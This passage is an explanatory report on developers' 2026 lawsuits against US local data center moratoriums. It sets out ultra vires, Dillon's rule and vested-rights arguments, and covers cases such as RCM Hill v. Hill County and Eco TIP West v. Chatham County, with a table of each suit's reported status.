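# Developers' lawsuits against local data center moratoriums in 2026: the legal grounds and the rulings

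## The local moratoriums and the developers who sued

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Demand for artificial intelligence has set off a boom in data center construction, and in 2026 many US towns, cities and counties responded with moratoriums, which are temporary halts on accepting, reviewing or granting applications for a kind of development. Some developers who had already spent money on sites sued. They argued that the local government had no legal power to impose a moratorium, that state law already protected their project, or that the moratorium violated the US Constitution's guarantees of due process, equal protection or payment for property that the government takes.

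Judges have so far decided few of the legal questions in these lawsuits. Hill County, Texas, repealed its moratorium about a week after a developer sued, before any ruling. In October, a federal court largely dismissed a developer's suit against Nashville, as Akers reported in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*, but the developer was left free to try again.

Local governments adopted 80 data center moratoriums in June 2026 alone, compared with 59 in all of 2025, according to one tracker cited in Arnold & Porter's *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026), a law firm's survey of data center litigation dated August 14. Both figures count adoptions, so they do not show how many moratoriums were in force on a given day. The firm also cites a July 30 Heatmap News tally of more than 530 local laws that sought to ban or restrict data centers, a broader category.

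### What a moratorium does to an application

A developer normally files an application with the local planning department. The staff check it against the zoning code and approve it, reject it or send it to a public hearing. A moratorium stops this process before anyone has judged the plans.

In DeKalb County, Georgia, on the eastern side of Atlanta, Shadowbox Studios wants to build a data center of more than 1 million square feet on 155 acres on International Park Drive, according to 95.5 WSB's *Plans for massive metro Atlanta data center hit another roadblock* (2026). On June 12, 2026, the planning staff declined to accept an application for processing because of the moratorium, according to DeKalb County's *Planning Department Staff Analysis* (2026). The company treats this as a denial. In a letter of appeal, Shadowbox (2026) asked the county's Zoning Board of Appeals to approve the application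 and to recognize a right to build that the company says it acquired before the July 8, 2025 moratorium. Whether an unprocessed application counts as a denied one can matter in court, because judges often decline to hear a land-use dispute until the local government has reached a final decision, a requirement known as ripeness.

Moratoriums also differ in what they halt. Nashville's applied to permits and DeKalb's applies to the processing of new applications, while Hill County's barred developers from starting construction, according to RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026). Even a short pause can hurt a developer that holds land under purchase contracts or needs to qualify for a connection to the power grid in the meantime. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that RCM Hill had contracts for more than 800 acres and argued that the pause threatened its ability to meet Texas electricity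 regulators' conditions for a connection.

Unlike a moratorium, a ban forbids a land use with no end date. Officials who want a ban may doubt that it would survive in court. At a town hall in December 2025, residents told DeKalb commissioner Ted Terry that they did not want data centers at all. Terry replied that the county could not legally make its moratorium permanent because "there are constitutional issues there" (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). A moratorium can still last a long time. In June 2026 the county commission extended DeKalb's by 100 days, to September 30, according to WABE's *DeKalb County Commission extends data center moratorium* (2026). Capital B reported that the end date has since moved to March 30, 2027, which would make the moratorium more than twenty months long.

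Local governments can also change their zoning codes, the permanent rules on what owners may build and where. Nashville's Metro Council, the city-county legislature, did this on July 21, when it passed new data center regulations and unanimously approved a pause on data center permits until December 1, Nashville Scene reported. The regulations limit where data centers can go based on their size and energy use, how much noise they can make, and how often they can run fossil-fuel generators on site. Courtney Johnston, the council member who sponsored the moratorium, said in WPLN's report that the pause would give the council time to refine the regulations.

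Nashville's moratorium has expired, but the regulations remain, and they do not permit a data center on the site beside the Nashville Zoo where the Atlanta company DC BLOX wants to build, according to Focal News' *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026). The project still depended on which rules governed its July application, and on December 3 the city's Board of Zoning Appeals ruled that DC BLOX could not proceed under the old ones, as Montesinos reported in *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center* (2026). *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, the law firm WilmerHale's advice to clients, makes the general point that the requirements a local government adopts during a pause may matter more to a developer's project than the pause itself.

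### Why so many local governments adopted them

Public opposition preceded the measures in Nashville and Hill County, and it has continued in DeKalb. Opponents object to data centers' use of electricity and water and to their effect on air quality. Capital B reported concern in DeKalb about sewage overflows and broken water mains in a system that would have to serve very large new buildings. WPLN attributed both Nashville measures largely to an outcry over the zoo site and a second facility planned on Fisk University's campus. The council went from proposal to passage in less than two months.

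The Texas Tribune found that almost half of the data centers planned in Texas would be in unincorporated areas, outside city limits, compared with 12% of existing ones. County governments now face a kind of project that used to go mainly to cities.

Many zoning codes are also older than the current boom and have no category for data centers. DeKalb's 2015 ordinance does not list them. The planning department told Shadowbox in an email that it regarded the use as closest to "communications", which the code allows in two zoning districts without special permission, according to WSB-TV's *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium* (2026). Nashville's zoning administrator, Joel Hargis, first classified the DC BLOX plan as an office and later as a warehouse, Focal News reported. A moratorium gives a council time to write a definition and decide where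 data centers belong. But the gap in the code also helps developers, who can point to what staff told them before the council acted. Several of the suits depend on such statements.

States have taken similar steps. On July 14, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year halt on discretionary environmental permits for data centers that would draw more than 50 megawatts. WilmerHale describes the order as the first statewide moratorium. A state has much more freedom than a county to impose a moratorium.

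### The legal machinery

In the United States, the general power to regulate land belongs to the states, and each state's constitution and statutes determine how far its towns, cities and counties may zone. Texas gives zoning authority to its cities but generally not to its counties, so RCM Hill could argue that Hill County had "exceeded its lawful powers". Lawyers call an act that exceeds a public body's legal powers *ultra vires*, and a court that finds an act ultra vires treats it as void.

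A zoning code divides land into districts and lists the permitted uses in each. A *use by right* needs no discretionary approval, so staff must issue the permit if the plans meet the written standards. Other uses need a special permit, which a board or council can refuse after a hearing. The ordinance that DeKalb was drafting in June would require a special permit for most data centers, WABE reported. A developer that could build by right before a moratorium is in a stronger position than one that needed officials to agree, because it can argue that the law entitled it to a permit. It may also claim a *vested right* to finish a project under the rules in force at an earlier date. State law determines when such a right arises.

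Constitutional claims against local governments usually rely on Section 1983, an 1871 federal statute that lets people and companies sue local governments and officials for violating constitutional rights. The statute creates no rights, so the plaintiff must identify one in the Constitution. To hold the government itself liable, the plaintiff must also show that an official policy or custom caused the violation, rather than an employee's mistake. A council's ordinance easily qualifies. A successful plaintiff can obtain damages or a court order and can usually recover its lawyers' fees, which is a serious risk for a small county.

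Developers can sue in state or federal court. State courts routinely interpret state zoning law and can also decide federal constitutional claims. Federal courts hear federal claims and may decide closely related state-law claims with them. If a developer includes a federal claim in a state suit, the defendant can usually move the case to federal court. Eco TIP (2026) sued Chatham County, North Carolina, in the county's Superior Court, citing state statutes on declaratory judgments and land-use planning.

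Hexa Builders sued Monroe Township, New Jersey, in state court, but the case is now before a federal judge, Edward Kiel, and there is a dispute over which court should rule first. Hexa's lawyer told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that state courts should rule first on the local land-use law because they have more expertise in it. The lawyer conceded that a finding that the township had followed that law would hurt the federal claims.

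Some disputes go through a board of zoning appeals at the same time. This local body reviews decisions by zoning staff, and a court can usually review the board's decision. The board can decide how the zoning code applies to a site, but it does not award damages for a constitutional violation.

A defendant often responds to a lawsuit with a *motion to dismiss*. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would add up to a plausible legal claim. Neither side calls witnesses, so a developer that defeats the motion hasn't proved its case, and one that loses may have a sound case that its lawyers described badly. A *dismissal with prejudice* ends the claim unless a higher court reverses it, while a *dismissal without prejudice* lets the plaintiff file the claim again. The judge in Nashville dismissed the suit without prejudice, partly because the developer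 was inconsistent about what kind of property interest it was asserting, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*.

A moratorium can end before a lawsuit against it is decided. Nashville's ended 133 days after the council's vote. A developer may therefore ask for a *preliminary injunction*, an order that suspends the measure while the case continues. In federal court, it must show that it is likely to win, that it will otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, that the balance of hardship favors it and that the order would serve the public interest. Irreparable harm is harder to show if the developer has also put a dollar figure on its losses. The Nashville judge refused DC BLOX an injunction, Byrom reported in *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied* (2026). Once a moratorium expires or is repealed, a request to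 strike it down usually serves no purpose, though a claim for damages can continue.

### The order of the suits

The suits drew wide notice in August. On August 12, Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums* relayed a Bloomberg Law report that developers had begun suing local governments. It cited suits against Hill County, Texas, and Hawkins County, Tennessee, both filed before the article appeared. RCM Hill had sued Hill County on May 27, and that case was already over. The exact filing date of the Hawkins County suit is unconfirmed.

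Hill County's one-year halt is a moratorium because it has an end date, though Tom's Hardware called it a ban. Tom's Hardware also described the Hawkins County measure as a ban on data centers, but Napoli Shkolnik's *Data Center Bans & Moratoriums*, a law firm's page for prospective clients, describes a ban on cryptocurrency mining and a suit by a mining company.

The litigation had begun by April. *Developer Fights NC County's Data Center Moratorium* (Dixon, 2026) reported Eco TIP's suit on April 27. The company plans a 750-megawatt project on land zoned for heavy industry, but a 12-month moratorium blocks it, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). In May, RCM Hill demanded $100 million in what K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026) describes as a takings-based claim, and Hexa Builders sued on June 5. By July 29, two weeks before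 the Tom's Hardware article, *Amid US community pushback on data centers, developers fight back in court* (Miller, 2026) already described a growing wave of lawsuits.

Developers filed three new suits over moratoriums in August. Shadowbox sued DeKalb County on August 7. DC BLOX sued Nashville on August 11, accusing the city of acting hastily once news of its project came out (Axios, *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium*, 2026). By August 20, Raeden Acquisitions and Cal Realty had sued Gibraltar, a small city south of Detroit (Petrus, *Data center developer sues Gibraltar, claiming moratorium unlawfully halted project*, 2026). The two companies want to build a 100-megawatt data center on the former McLouth Steel site (Allnutt, *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*, 2026).

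Reports from DeKalb seem to describe a single lawsuit. WSB-TV's *Another company says DeKalb leaders promised they could build a data center* (2026) reports that two companies complained that the planning department had promised them the right to build, but only one had sued. Capital B, citing the local news site Decaturish, names the plaintiffs as Shadowbox and an affiliated real estate company. That affiliate may be Henrico 183, which joined Shadowbox in the zoning appeal.

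Arnold & Porter and WilmerHale mention other cases in Urbana, Ohio, and Imperial County, California. Arnold & Porter also lists a federal suit in which Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing accuses City of Imperial officials of First Amendment retaliation.

The table gives the last reported status of each suit over a moratorium, ban or refusal as of December 6, 2026. An asterisk marks a suit from August, and a dash marks an unconfirmed point.

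| Plaintiff | Defendant | Court | Filed in 2026 | Measure challenged | Claims | Sum or order sought | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eco TIP West | Chatham County, North Carolina | State (Superior Court) | April | 12-month moratorium | Vested rights; lack of legal power; faulty procedure | Order voiding the moratorium | No decision on the merits by August 14, per Arnold & Porter |
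| RCM Hill | Hill County, Texas, and three commissioners | Federal (Western District of Texas) | May 27 | Moratorium of May 12 | Lack of legal power; taking | $100 million | Over: county repealed the moratorium, and the developer dropped the suit for $100,000 in legal fees, per WilmerHale |
| Hexa Builders | Monroe Township, New Jersey | State, then federal | June 5 | Refusal of a data center and warehouse | Breach of land-use law; constitutional claims | — | Dispute over the choice of court in early August, per The Philadelphia Inquirer |
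| Developer of a project that would be California's largest data center | Imperial County, California | — | By July 28 | Emergency moratorium | No immediate threat to justify an emergency measure | — | Court questioned the county at a hearing on July 28, per WilmerHale |
| Cryptocurrency-mining company | Hawkins County, Tennessee | — | Before the August 12 article | Ban on cryptocurrency mining | Due process; equal protection | — | — |
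| Thor Equities and others | Urbana, Ohio | Federal (Southern District of Ohio) | By August 14 | Moratorium | Lack of legal power; faulty procedure | — | No decision on the merits by August 14, per Arnold & Porter |
| Shadowbox Studios and an affiliate | DeKalb County, Georgia | — | August 7* | Moratorium of July 2025, with extensions | County misled the company about its right to build; moratorium illegal | $30 million | Pending; moratorium runs to March 30, 2027, per Capital B |
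| DC BLOX | Metro Nashville, Tennessee | Federal | August 11* | Moratorium from July 21 to December 1 | Equal protection; loss of a property interest | Order striking down the moratorium; preliminary injunction | Largely dismissed without prejudice in October; further hearing set for December 1, per Focal News |
| Raeden Acquisitions and Cal Realty | Gibraltar, Michigan | Federal | August, by the 20th* | Moratorium | Unlawful halt to an application | — | — |

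## Claims that the local government had no power to impose a moratorium

A developer that makes this claim argues that the moratorium never became law, so it does not need to show that the moratorium treated it unfairly or that it already had a right to build. American local governments have only the powers that their state gives them, so a judge checks whether a state constitutional provision or statute authorizes a halt on development. Some statutes, such as North Carolina's, mention moratoriums directly. In other states, a court may find that a broader power, such as the power to zone, includes the power to impose a moratorium. If the judge finds neither express nor implied authority, the moratorium is ultra vires, or beyond the local government's legal power.

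Whether a local government had the power to impose a moratorium is mostly a question of law, so a court can decide it early, without a long dispute over facts. But the claim rarely wins a developer money, because a court that finds a moratorium void will normally declare it void and forbid officials to enforce it. A developer that wants damages has to add a constitutional claim, as RCM Hill did with its $100 million takings claim. Even so, K&L Gates expected county authority to be "the principal and perhaps the strongest line of attack" for developers in Texas.

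### Dillon's rule and home rule

States differ in how readily their courts find an implied power. The strict approach is *Dillon's rule*, named after a nineteenth-century Iowa judge. Under this rule, a local government has only the powers that state law expressly grants, those that the grants necessarily or fairly imply, and those that are essential, not merely convenient, to its declared purposes. If there is reasonable doubt about whether a local government has a power, the court decides that it does not.

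The Texas Supreme Court adopted this test in *Foster v. City of Waco* in 1923 and applied it to a county official in *State v. Hollins* in 2020. There, the county clerk in Houston wanted to mail ballot applications to every registered voter. No statute forbade the mailing, but the court held that the clerk could not do it because no statute authorized it. RCM Hill relied heavily on *Hollins*.

*Home rule* starts from the opposite presumption. A state constitution or statute lets a local government run its own affairs without a separate grant of each power. In Texas, a city with more than 5,000 inhabitants can adopt a home-rule charter, which gives it a general *police power* to make rules for public health, safety and welfare unless state or federal law forbids them. A Texas county has no such general power, as RCM Hill noted in *Plaintiff's Original Complaint*, so it has to find a law that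 permits its moratorium. A developer suing a home-rule city must instead find a law that prohibits the moratorium.

Counties are often more vulnerable to this claim because they began as administrative branches of the state, set up to run courts, keep records and maintain roads. Many states later gave them some power over land use, but often less than cities have. Georgia is one exception. Its constitution gives zoning power to both counties and cities, so DeKalb County can cite a source of authority that Hill County lacked.

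### RCM Hill v. Hill County

RCM Hill's site is in an unincorporated part of Hill County, between Fort Worth and Waco. From April 2025 to January 2026 the company signed four contracts to buy a total of more than 800 acres for over $80 million. It planned a 1,235-megawatt data center and says it spent nearly $1 million on land rights, deposits and studies.

The company also asked the county which approvals it needed. County Judge Shane Brassell, who presides over the commissioners court, the county's governing body, replied in a signed letter that the county had no zoning plan and required no building permits. The letter mattered for the project's electricity supply because the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, was preparing a joint study of large projects called Batch Zero. To take part, a developer had to attest that it held every discretionary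 local approval or needed none.

On May 12, 2026, RCM Hill learned that ERCOT had approved its technical studies. The same day, the commissioners voted 3–2 to bar the start of data center construction in unincorporated areas for up to a year. The company said it could no longer make the attestation, which was next due on July 10. It demanded a repeal by May 20 and, when the county did not act, sued in federal court on May 27.

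RCM Hill's argument followed Dillon's rule closely. Under the Texas constitution, a commissioners court has only the power over county business that the constitution or a statute gives it. The company listed powers that Hill County might cite, including those over roads, county property and the subdivision of land. It argued that a moratorium could not be indispensable to any of them, because a county can exercise them all without stopping a lawful use of private land countywide. According to the complaint, the moratorium referred to public welfare but identified no statute that gave the county the power to impose it.

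RCM Hill also cited a 2023 opinion in which the Texas attorney general's office concluded that Franklin County could not adopt a moratorium on solar power. Such opinions do not bind courts, but this one addressed nearly the same question. The complaint gives only RCM Hill's side of the argument, and the county's response never came before a judge.

The complaint also quotes officials at the May 12 meeting. Brassell said "it's illegal" and then voted for the moratorium. Jim Holcomb, another commissioner who voted for it, said there was no right way to adopt it because it was against the law. When one member asked David Holmes, the county attorney, whether a revision would help, Holmes answered, "I don't believe you have the legal authority". These remarks made the county look reckless, but a judge would still have had to decide from the statutes whether it had the power to adopt the moratorium.

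RCM Hill sued both the county and the three commissioners who voted yes, partly because of a Texas rule on immunity. State law often shields a local government from suit, but the Texas Supreme Court held in *City of El Paso v. Heinrich* (2009) that a plaintiff can seek an order against officials who act without legal authority. Texas lawyers call this an ultra vires suit.

### The repeal and the checklist

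The commissioners unanimously repealed the moratorium on June 4, eight days after RCM Hill sued. The moratorium had lasted 23 days, although some reports say two weeks. County leaders said they wanted to protect taxpayers from potential liability, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026).

Hill County repealed its moratorium before any judge ruled on whether Texas law allowed it, so other courts have no decision to follow. Another county could adopt the same moratorium and defend it with arguments that Hill County never made. Officials can also repeal a measure they believe is lawful because defending it would cost too much. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) describes the repeal as appearing to validate the premise that Texas counties lack broad power to halt projects.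 The repeal does suggest that the commissioners expected to lose, which is unsurprising given their own attorney's advice, but it is much weaker evidence of how a court would have ruled.

The lawsuit was still moving forward two weeks after the repeal, Lakelander (2026) reported. RCM Hill then withdrew it, and Hill County agreed to pay $100,000 toward the company's legal fees, according to KXXV. The settlement payment was 0.1 percent of the sum that RCM Hill had demanded.

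Brassell told KXXV that the suit "still feels like a loss in many ways" but had revealed projects that the county did not know about. The moratorium was brief but had some effect. Brassell told The Texas Tribune that some less desirable projects had left the county and that the pause had given the county time to write a checklist for developers.

That checklist replaced the moratorium. It requires developers of major industrial projects to report their expected water use, traffic, noise and economic effects, and to notify nearby residents and local media, according to FOX 4's *Texas county lifts data center moratorium amid pressure from developer lawsuit*. Brassell believes the checklist has a stronger legal basis and told Goldenstein that various state statutes authorize it.

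The checklist is easier to defend than a halt because a developer that supplies the information can go ahead. But the county still needs a statute that lets it demand that information, and K&L Gates considers it an open question whether the county has that authority. If officials refused projects because they disliked the water use, the checklist would become a discretionary approval, and a developer could make RCM Hill's argument again.

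Other counties have also had to decide whether a measure halts projects or reviews them. In February, Hays County, south of Austin, considered a pause on data centers but backed off. Its lawyers advised that calling the measure a pause instead of a moratorium probably would not matter in court, Weilbacher (2026) reported. On July 27, Austin County, west of Houston, adopted what it called a moratorium, but the measure sets up a vetting process and does not prohibit construction outright, according to The Sealy News' *AUSTIN COUNTY APPROVES MORATORIUM ON AI DATA CENTERS, BATTERY STORAGE* (2026). It may be closer to Hill County's checklist than to Hill County's moratorium.

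### Hood County and the power to review

Eight data centers are planned in Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, and local officials say they have no power to stop them (Martinez, Tauber and colleagues, 2026, *The 8 data centers that could transform one Texas county*). The county commissioners nevertheless considered a moratorium in February. The proposal relied on Chapter 231, Subchapter K, of the Texas Local Government Code, which, according to the proposal, lets the commissioners adopt development regulations for unincorporated areas, including land that drains into Lake Granbury.

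State senator Paul Bettencourt and state representative Jared Patterson objected in a letter, citing House Bill 2559, a law in effect since September 2025 that regulates how Texas cities impose moratoriums. They argued that the law would also have covered counties if counties had the same power, according to Texas Scorecard. State representative Shelby Slawson agreed that counties have only the powers that state law gives them, but replied that the two lawmakers had overlooked Subchapter K. Slawson said the legislature had expressly given Hood County regulatory authority in 1999, Texas Scorecard reported.

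Slawson's reply could succeed under Dillon's rule because it relies on an express grant of power. But a power to regulate how people develop land does not clearly include a power to stop them from developing it, and a Texas court would resolve any reasonable doubt against the county. No court has had to decide the question because the commissioners rejected the moratorium twice.

A Hood County judge did rule in July on a different question. National CRE Holdings and Greenland Capital, which wanted to build two data center campuses called Project Red and Project Yellow, argued that their plans had been approved automatically. They said the county had missed the 30-day deadline under Texas law for acting on a development plan.

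The county answered that the companies had not filed a "development plan", which the statute defines with a list of documents that includes preliminary plats, site plans and land development applications. District Judge Bryan Bufkin sided with the county and dismissed the claims with prejudice, according to KTTZ's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026). He did so by granting a *plea to the jurisdiction*, a Texas motion asserting that the court has no power to hear a claim. The companies indicated in court filings that they would appeal, although KTTZ also reported that their plans were not immediately clear.

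The ruling means that Hood County did not approve the two projects by failing to respond, so it can keep reviewing them. KTTZ describes the order as reinforcing the county's authority to consider water, infrastructure and rural character before it grants approval. But the dispute was about the deadline for a county's response, and other statutes determine whether and on what grounds it may reject a project. The judge also did not decide whether the county could stop accepting plans altogether, as it would under a moratorium. Still, a county that faces no deadline can delay a project for a long time without adopting a moratorium, so the developers have reason to appeal.

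### The Texas governor's pause

Governor Greg Abbott's first order pausing data center approvals in Texas applied only to projects seeking a connection to the ERCOT grid. On August 3, 2026, he told the state's Public Utility Commission and ERCOT to audit all of these projects before any moved forward, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). The order did not stop data centers that generate their own power or those in places outside the ERCOT grid, such as El Paso, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). About 300 large data centers faced possible delays, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

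On September 21, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). This narrowed the gap for projects with their own power, because the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality issues air permits for gas-fueled plants and diesel generators. The commission also issues the stormwater permits that large sites need before clearing land.

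The agency's compliance soon came into dispute. Abbott had told it to stop issuing "all permits related to data center projects". In an October letter, the agency told the governor that it had paused permits for construction or infrastructure "directly supporting data centers", which may cover fewer permits. The advocacy group Public Citizen said the agency had approved at least six stormwater permits for data centers after the order. A day later, the agency announced that it had suspended them (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*).

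None of this gives Texas counties new power. Abbott's orders went to state bodies that already controlled grid connections and environmental permits, and a county cannot use their authority. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Abbott's June priorities for data centers included no proposal to expand local control. A county that adopted a moratorium today would face the same ultra vires argument that Hill County faced in May. Hays County commissioners have discussed asking the legislature for clearer authority. The legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027.

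The state's pause achieves part of what some counties wanted, with no legal risk to them. It also extended to ERCOT's Batch Zero review, the process RCM Hill had sued to stay in, which ERCOT put on hold after the August order.

### Eagan and other cities

Cities can usually find a source of power more easily than counties. In June, San Marcos became the first Texas city to adopt a data center moratorium, according to The Texas Tribune. Ma (2026), in *San Marcos ban data centers, testing its local control*, instead called the measure a ban and reported that land experts thought cities could have more success than counties because cities have zoning laws. The label matters more here than it did in Hays County because House Bill 2559 regulates city moratoriums, while a permanent ban would rest on a city's ordinary zoning power.

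Minnesota goes further and expressly lets its cities impose temporary halts. Under section 462.355, subdivision 4, of the Minnesota Statutes, a city that is studying a change to its land-use plan or rules, or has scheduled a hearing on one, can adopt an *interim ordinance* to protect the planning process and the health, safety and welfare of its citizens. The ordinance may "regulate, restrict, or prohibit any use, development, or subdivision" for up to one year. RCM Hill's central argument would fail in Minnesota because the statute expressly allows a halt.

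Eagan, a suburb of Saint Paul, adopted a one-year moratorium in February 2026. It focuses on projects within 500 feet of homes that would draw more than 20 megawatts. Eagan Capital, which owns a data center, sued on June 15 and asked for $50,000 in damages, according to MPR News' *Lawsuit filed against city of Eagan over one-year data center moratorium* (2026).

Eagan Capital also argues that the city lacked authority, but for a different reason. It says the state's Public Utilities Commission has "exclusive authority to regulate electricity demand in Minnesota". On this view, the city's power to pause development does not justify the moratorium, because a rule based on megawatts regulates electricity, which the state has reserved for the commission. Manzoni (2026) reported in *Eagan data center moratorium* that the suit has raised questions about local authority over electricity regulation.

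The company will have to show that the moratorium regulates electricity. MPR News describes the commission's work as setting rates and terms of service for utilities, and Eagan's moratorium sets neither. The city can argue that it used megawatts to measure a building's size and likely effect on neighbors, as a zoning code might use floor area. The 500-foot distance from homes supports that argument because it has nothing to do with the power supply.

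The city of Eagan also disputes that the moratorium caused the company's problem. In May the council denied Eagan Capital an interim use permit. Such a permit allows a temporary use and is unrelated to an interim ordinance. The city says its staff had found trailer-mounted chillers operating without permits, and that the proposed use was unlawful under the existing zoning. If that is right, Eagan Capital could win its challenge to the moratorium and still have no permit. The suit was pending in July, and its later status is unconfirmed.

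A city with express power to impose a moratorium may still back down when threatened with damages. Inver Grove Heights, which borders Eagan, also had a moratorium. Coen (2026), in *Inver Grove Heights City Council approves moratorium carve-out for proposed data center*, reported that the council approved an exemption for a proposed data center in September, after a lawsuit and the threat of tens of millions of dollars in damages. Like Hill County's repeal, the exemption shows how officials judged the risk of continuing, but it doesn't settle whether the moratorium was legal.

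State law may also allow a moratorium only under certain conditions. If a developer disputes that a local government has met them, the government has to defend its evidence as well as its reading of the statute. In California, the developer suing Imperial County argues that community opposition alone is not the "current and immediate threat" that an emergency moratorium requires. At the hearing on July 28, the court pressed the county to identify the "irreparable harm" that justified its moratorium, according to WilmerHale.

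## Claims that the project was already protected under state law

A developer can argue that a moratorium does not apply to its project because it has a vested right to finish the project under the earlier rules. It can make this argument even if it accepts that the local government had the power to adopt the moratorium. If the developer wins, it can go ahead while the moratorium still applies to everyone else. A successful ultra vires claim would end the moratorium for the whole community, so a judge may find it easier to recognize a vested right.

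Owning land with favorable zoning does not create a vested right. Councils can normally rezone property, and a company that buys a site because the code allows a data center there takes the risk that the code will change. The company gains a vested right only after some further event, which varies by state.

### What triggers a vested right

Some states protect a project from later rule changes once the owner files an application. In Washington State, for example, officials must judge a complete building permit application under the rules in force on the day it was filed. Other states protect the owner only once officials have issued a permit. Many also require the owner to have spent substantial money, or begun construction, in good-faith reliance on the government's approval. An owner usually lacks good faith if it rushed to spend money because it knew the rules were about to change.

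Suppose a company files a complete application for a data center on January 10. It would normally receive its permit on April 5 and start pouring foundations on June 1, but the county adopts a moratorium on March 1. The project can continue if state law protects it once the application is filed, but not if the law requires an issued permit. If the county had waited until May 1, the permit would have protected the company in a state that requires only a permit, but not in one that also requires construction or heavy spending.

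Some states, including Tennessee, have vested property rights statutes, and Tennessee's matters in the Nashville case. Michigan courts generally look for both a permit and actual construction, a test that is hard for the developers suing Gibraltar to meet.

A vested right preserves little beyond the old land-use rules. It does not reserve electricity or water for the project or replace an environmental permit that another agency must issue.

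### North Carolina's statutes

North Carolina expressly allows its counties and cities to halt development, as Minnesota does for its cities. Under section 160D-107 of the state's General Statutes, "local governments may adopt temporary moratoria on any development approval required by law". A development approval is a written approval that an owner needs before starting work, such as a zoning permit, site plan approval or building permit.

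The statute attaches conditions. A moratorium may last no longer than the local government needs to deal with the problem that prompted it, and the ordinance must contain four statements:

- what the problem is, which alternatives the local government considered and why they were inadequate
- which approvals the moratorium halts and how halting them will help
- when it ends and why it needs to last that long
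- what the local government will do in the meantime, and on what schedule

If a developer sues, the local government has to prove that it followed the procedure, and the developer can ask the court for an expedited hearing.

Under the same section, even a moratorium that a county adopts by the correct procedure does not apply to a project that has a valid building permit, or to one whose owner has already spent substantial sums "in good-faith reliance on a prior valid development approval". These exemptions do not hold if there is an imminent threat to public health or safety.

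Section 160D-108 covers vested rights more generally. Once a local government issues a development permit, later changes to its land-use rules "are not applicable or enforceable without the written consent of the owner". The owner does not have to show that it spent any money, but it can lose the right by deliberately abandoning work for 24 months.

Under a separate *permit choice* law, section 143-755, if the rules change before officials decide on an application, the applicant "may choose which adopted version of the rule or ordinance will apply". But under the moratorium statute, if a complete application was filed before a moratorium began, the choice applies "when permit processing resumes". The natural reading is that a county can pause the application but must later judge it under the old rules if the applicant prefers them.

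### Eco TIP West v. Chatham County

Eco TIP West owns an industrial park of more than 400 acres in the Moncure Megasite, southwest of Raleigh, which Chatham County and the state have promoted to large manufacturers. The county zoned the data center site for heavy industry in 1969 and updated the zoning in 2018. Eco TIP West says in its *Complaint* (2026) that it started work on the 750-megawatt project in 2022, demolishing an old industrial plant, grading land and extending water and sewer lines.

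The county issued its written confirmation because of a deadline at Duke Energy, the electric utility. Duke had the project in its queue of large customers, and in September 2025 it asked for proof that the zoning allowed a data center. Eco TIP sent the county a request on October 27. Two days later, Eco TIP's lawyer warned the county attorney that the company would lose its place in the queue without a letter by 5:30 that afternoon.

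That day, the county issued a document with a permit number and the title "Zoning Interpretation". Under it, data processing was a use by right on the land if the site had public water and sewer service; otherwise, the company would need a special use permit. On October 30, the water utility confirmed that it could serve the site, and the county's planning director, Jason Sullivan, issued an addendum confirming that the use was allowed "by right" on the listed parcels.

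On January 20, 2026, the county commissioners added a data center moratorium to their agenda at the start of a meeting. When they asked about legal risks, the county manager, Bryan Thompson, replied that active applications or projects could pose a risk but that the county had no such applications or projects at the time. Eco TIP says Thompson knew otherwise, because Bradley had called him about the project in October.

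On February 11 the commissioners unanimously adopted the moratorium for up to 12 months, although Thompson had first suggested six to eight. It covers data centers, data processing facilities and cryptocurrency mining in the county's unincorporated areas (Chatham County, 2026). The county explains on its web page *Data Center Moratorium* that it needed time to study noise, pollution and the demand for water and energy, and to set standards before it permitted any projects.

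Eco TIP filed a site plan at 3:09 p.m. on the day of the vote, before the commissioners adopted the moratorium. A week later, a county planner removed the plan from the agenda of the commission due to review it. The company then wrote to the county on March 2 to claim an exemption, with a list of its permits and records of more than $11 million in spending. The county attorney, Emily Meeker, replied on March 17, without giving reasons, that the planning department did not consider the project exempt. Eco TIP sued on April 23.

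### What Eco TIP asked the court to decide

Eco TIP first asked the judge to declare the whole moratorium void. It pointed to an apparent drafting error. The clause imposing the moratorium refers to approval of new zoning regulations, but the statute lets a county halt only development approvals. A later clause uses the correct term, so a judge could treat the error as harmless. Eco TIP also argued that the county had failed to list alternatives, which the statute requires, and that the county could have amended its code in 90 days.

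Eco TIP's most far-reaching argument concerned *down-zoning*, a zoning change that reduces the permitted uses of land. Local governments in North Carolina cannot initiate or enact such a change without the written consent of the affected owners. Eco TIP argued that a county cannot use a moratorium to prepare a rule it could not lawfully adopt. If that is right, many of the state's data center moratoriums are vulnerable to legal challenge, because local governments often impose them while preparing to stop allowing data centers by right (without discretionary approval).

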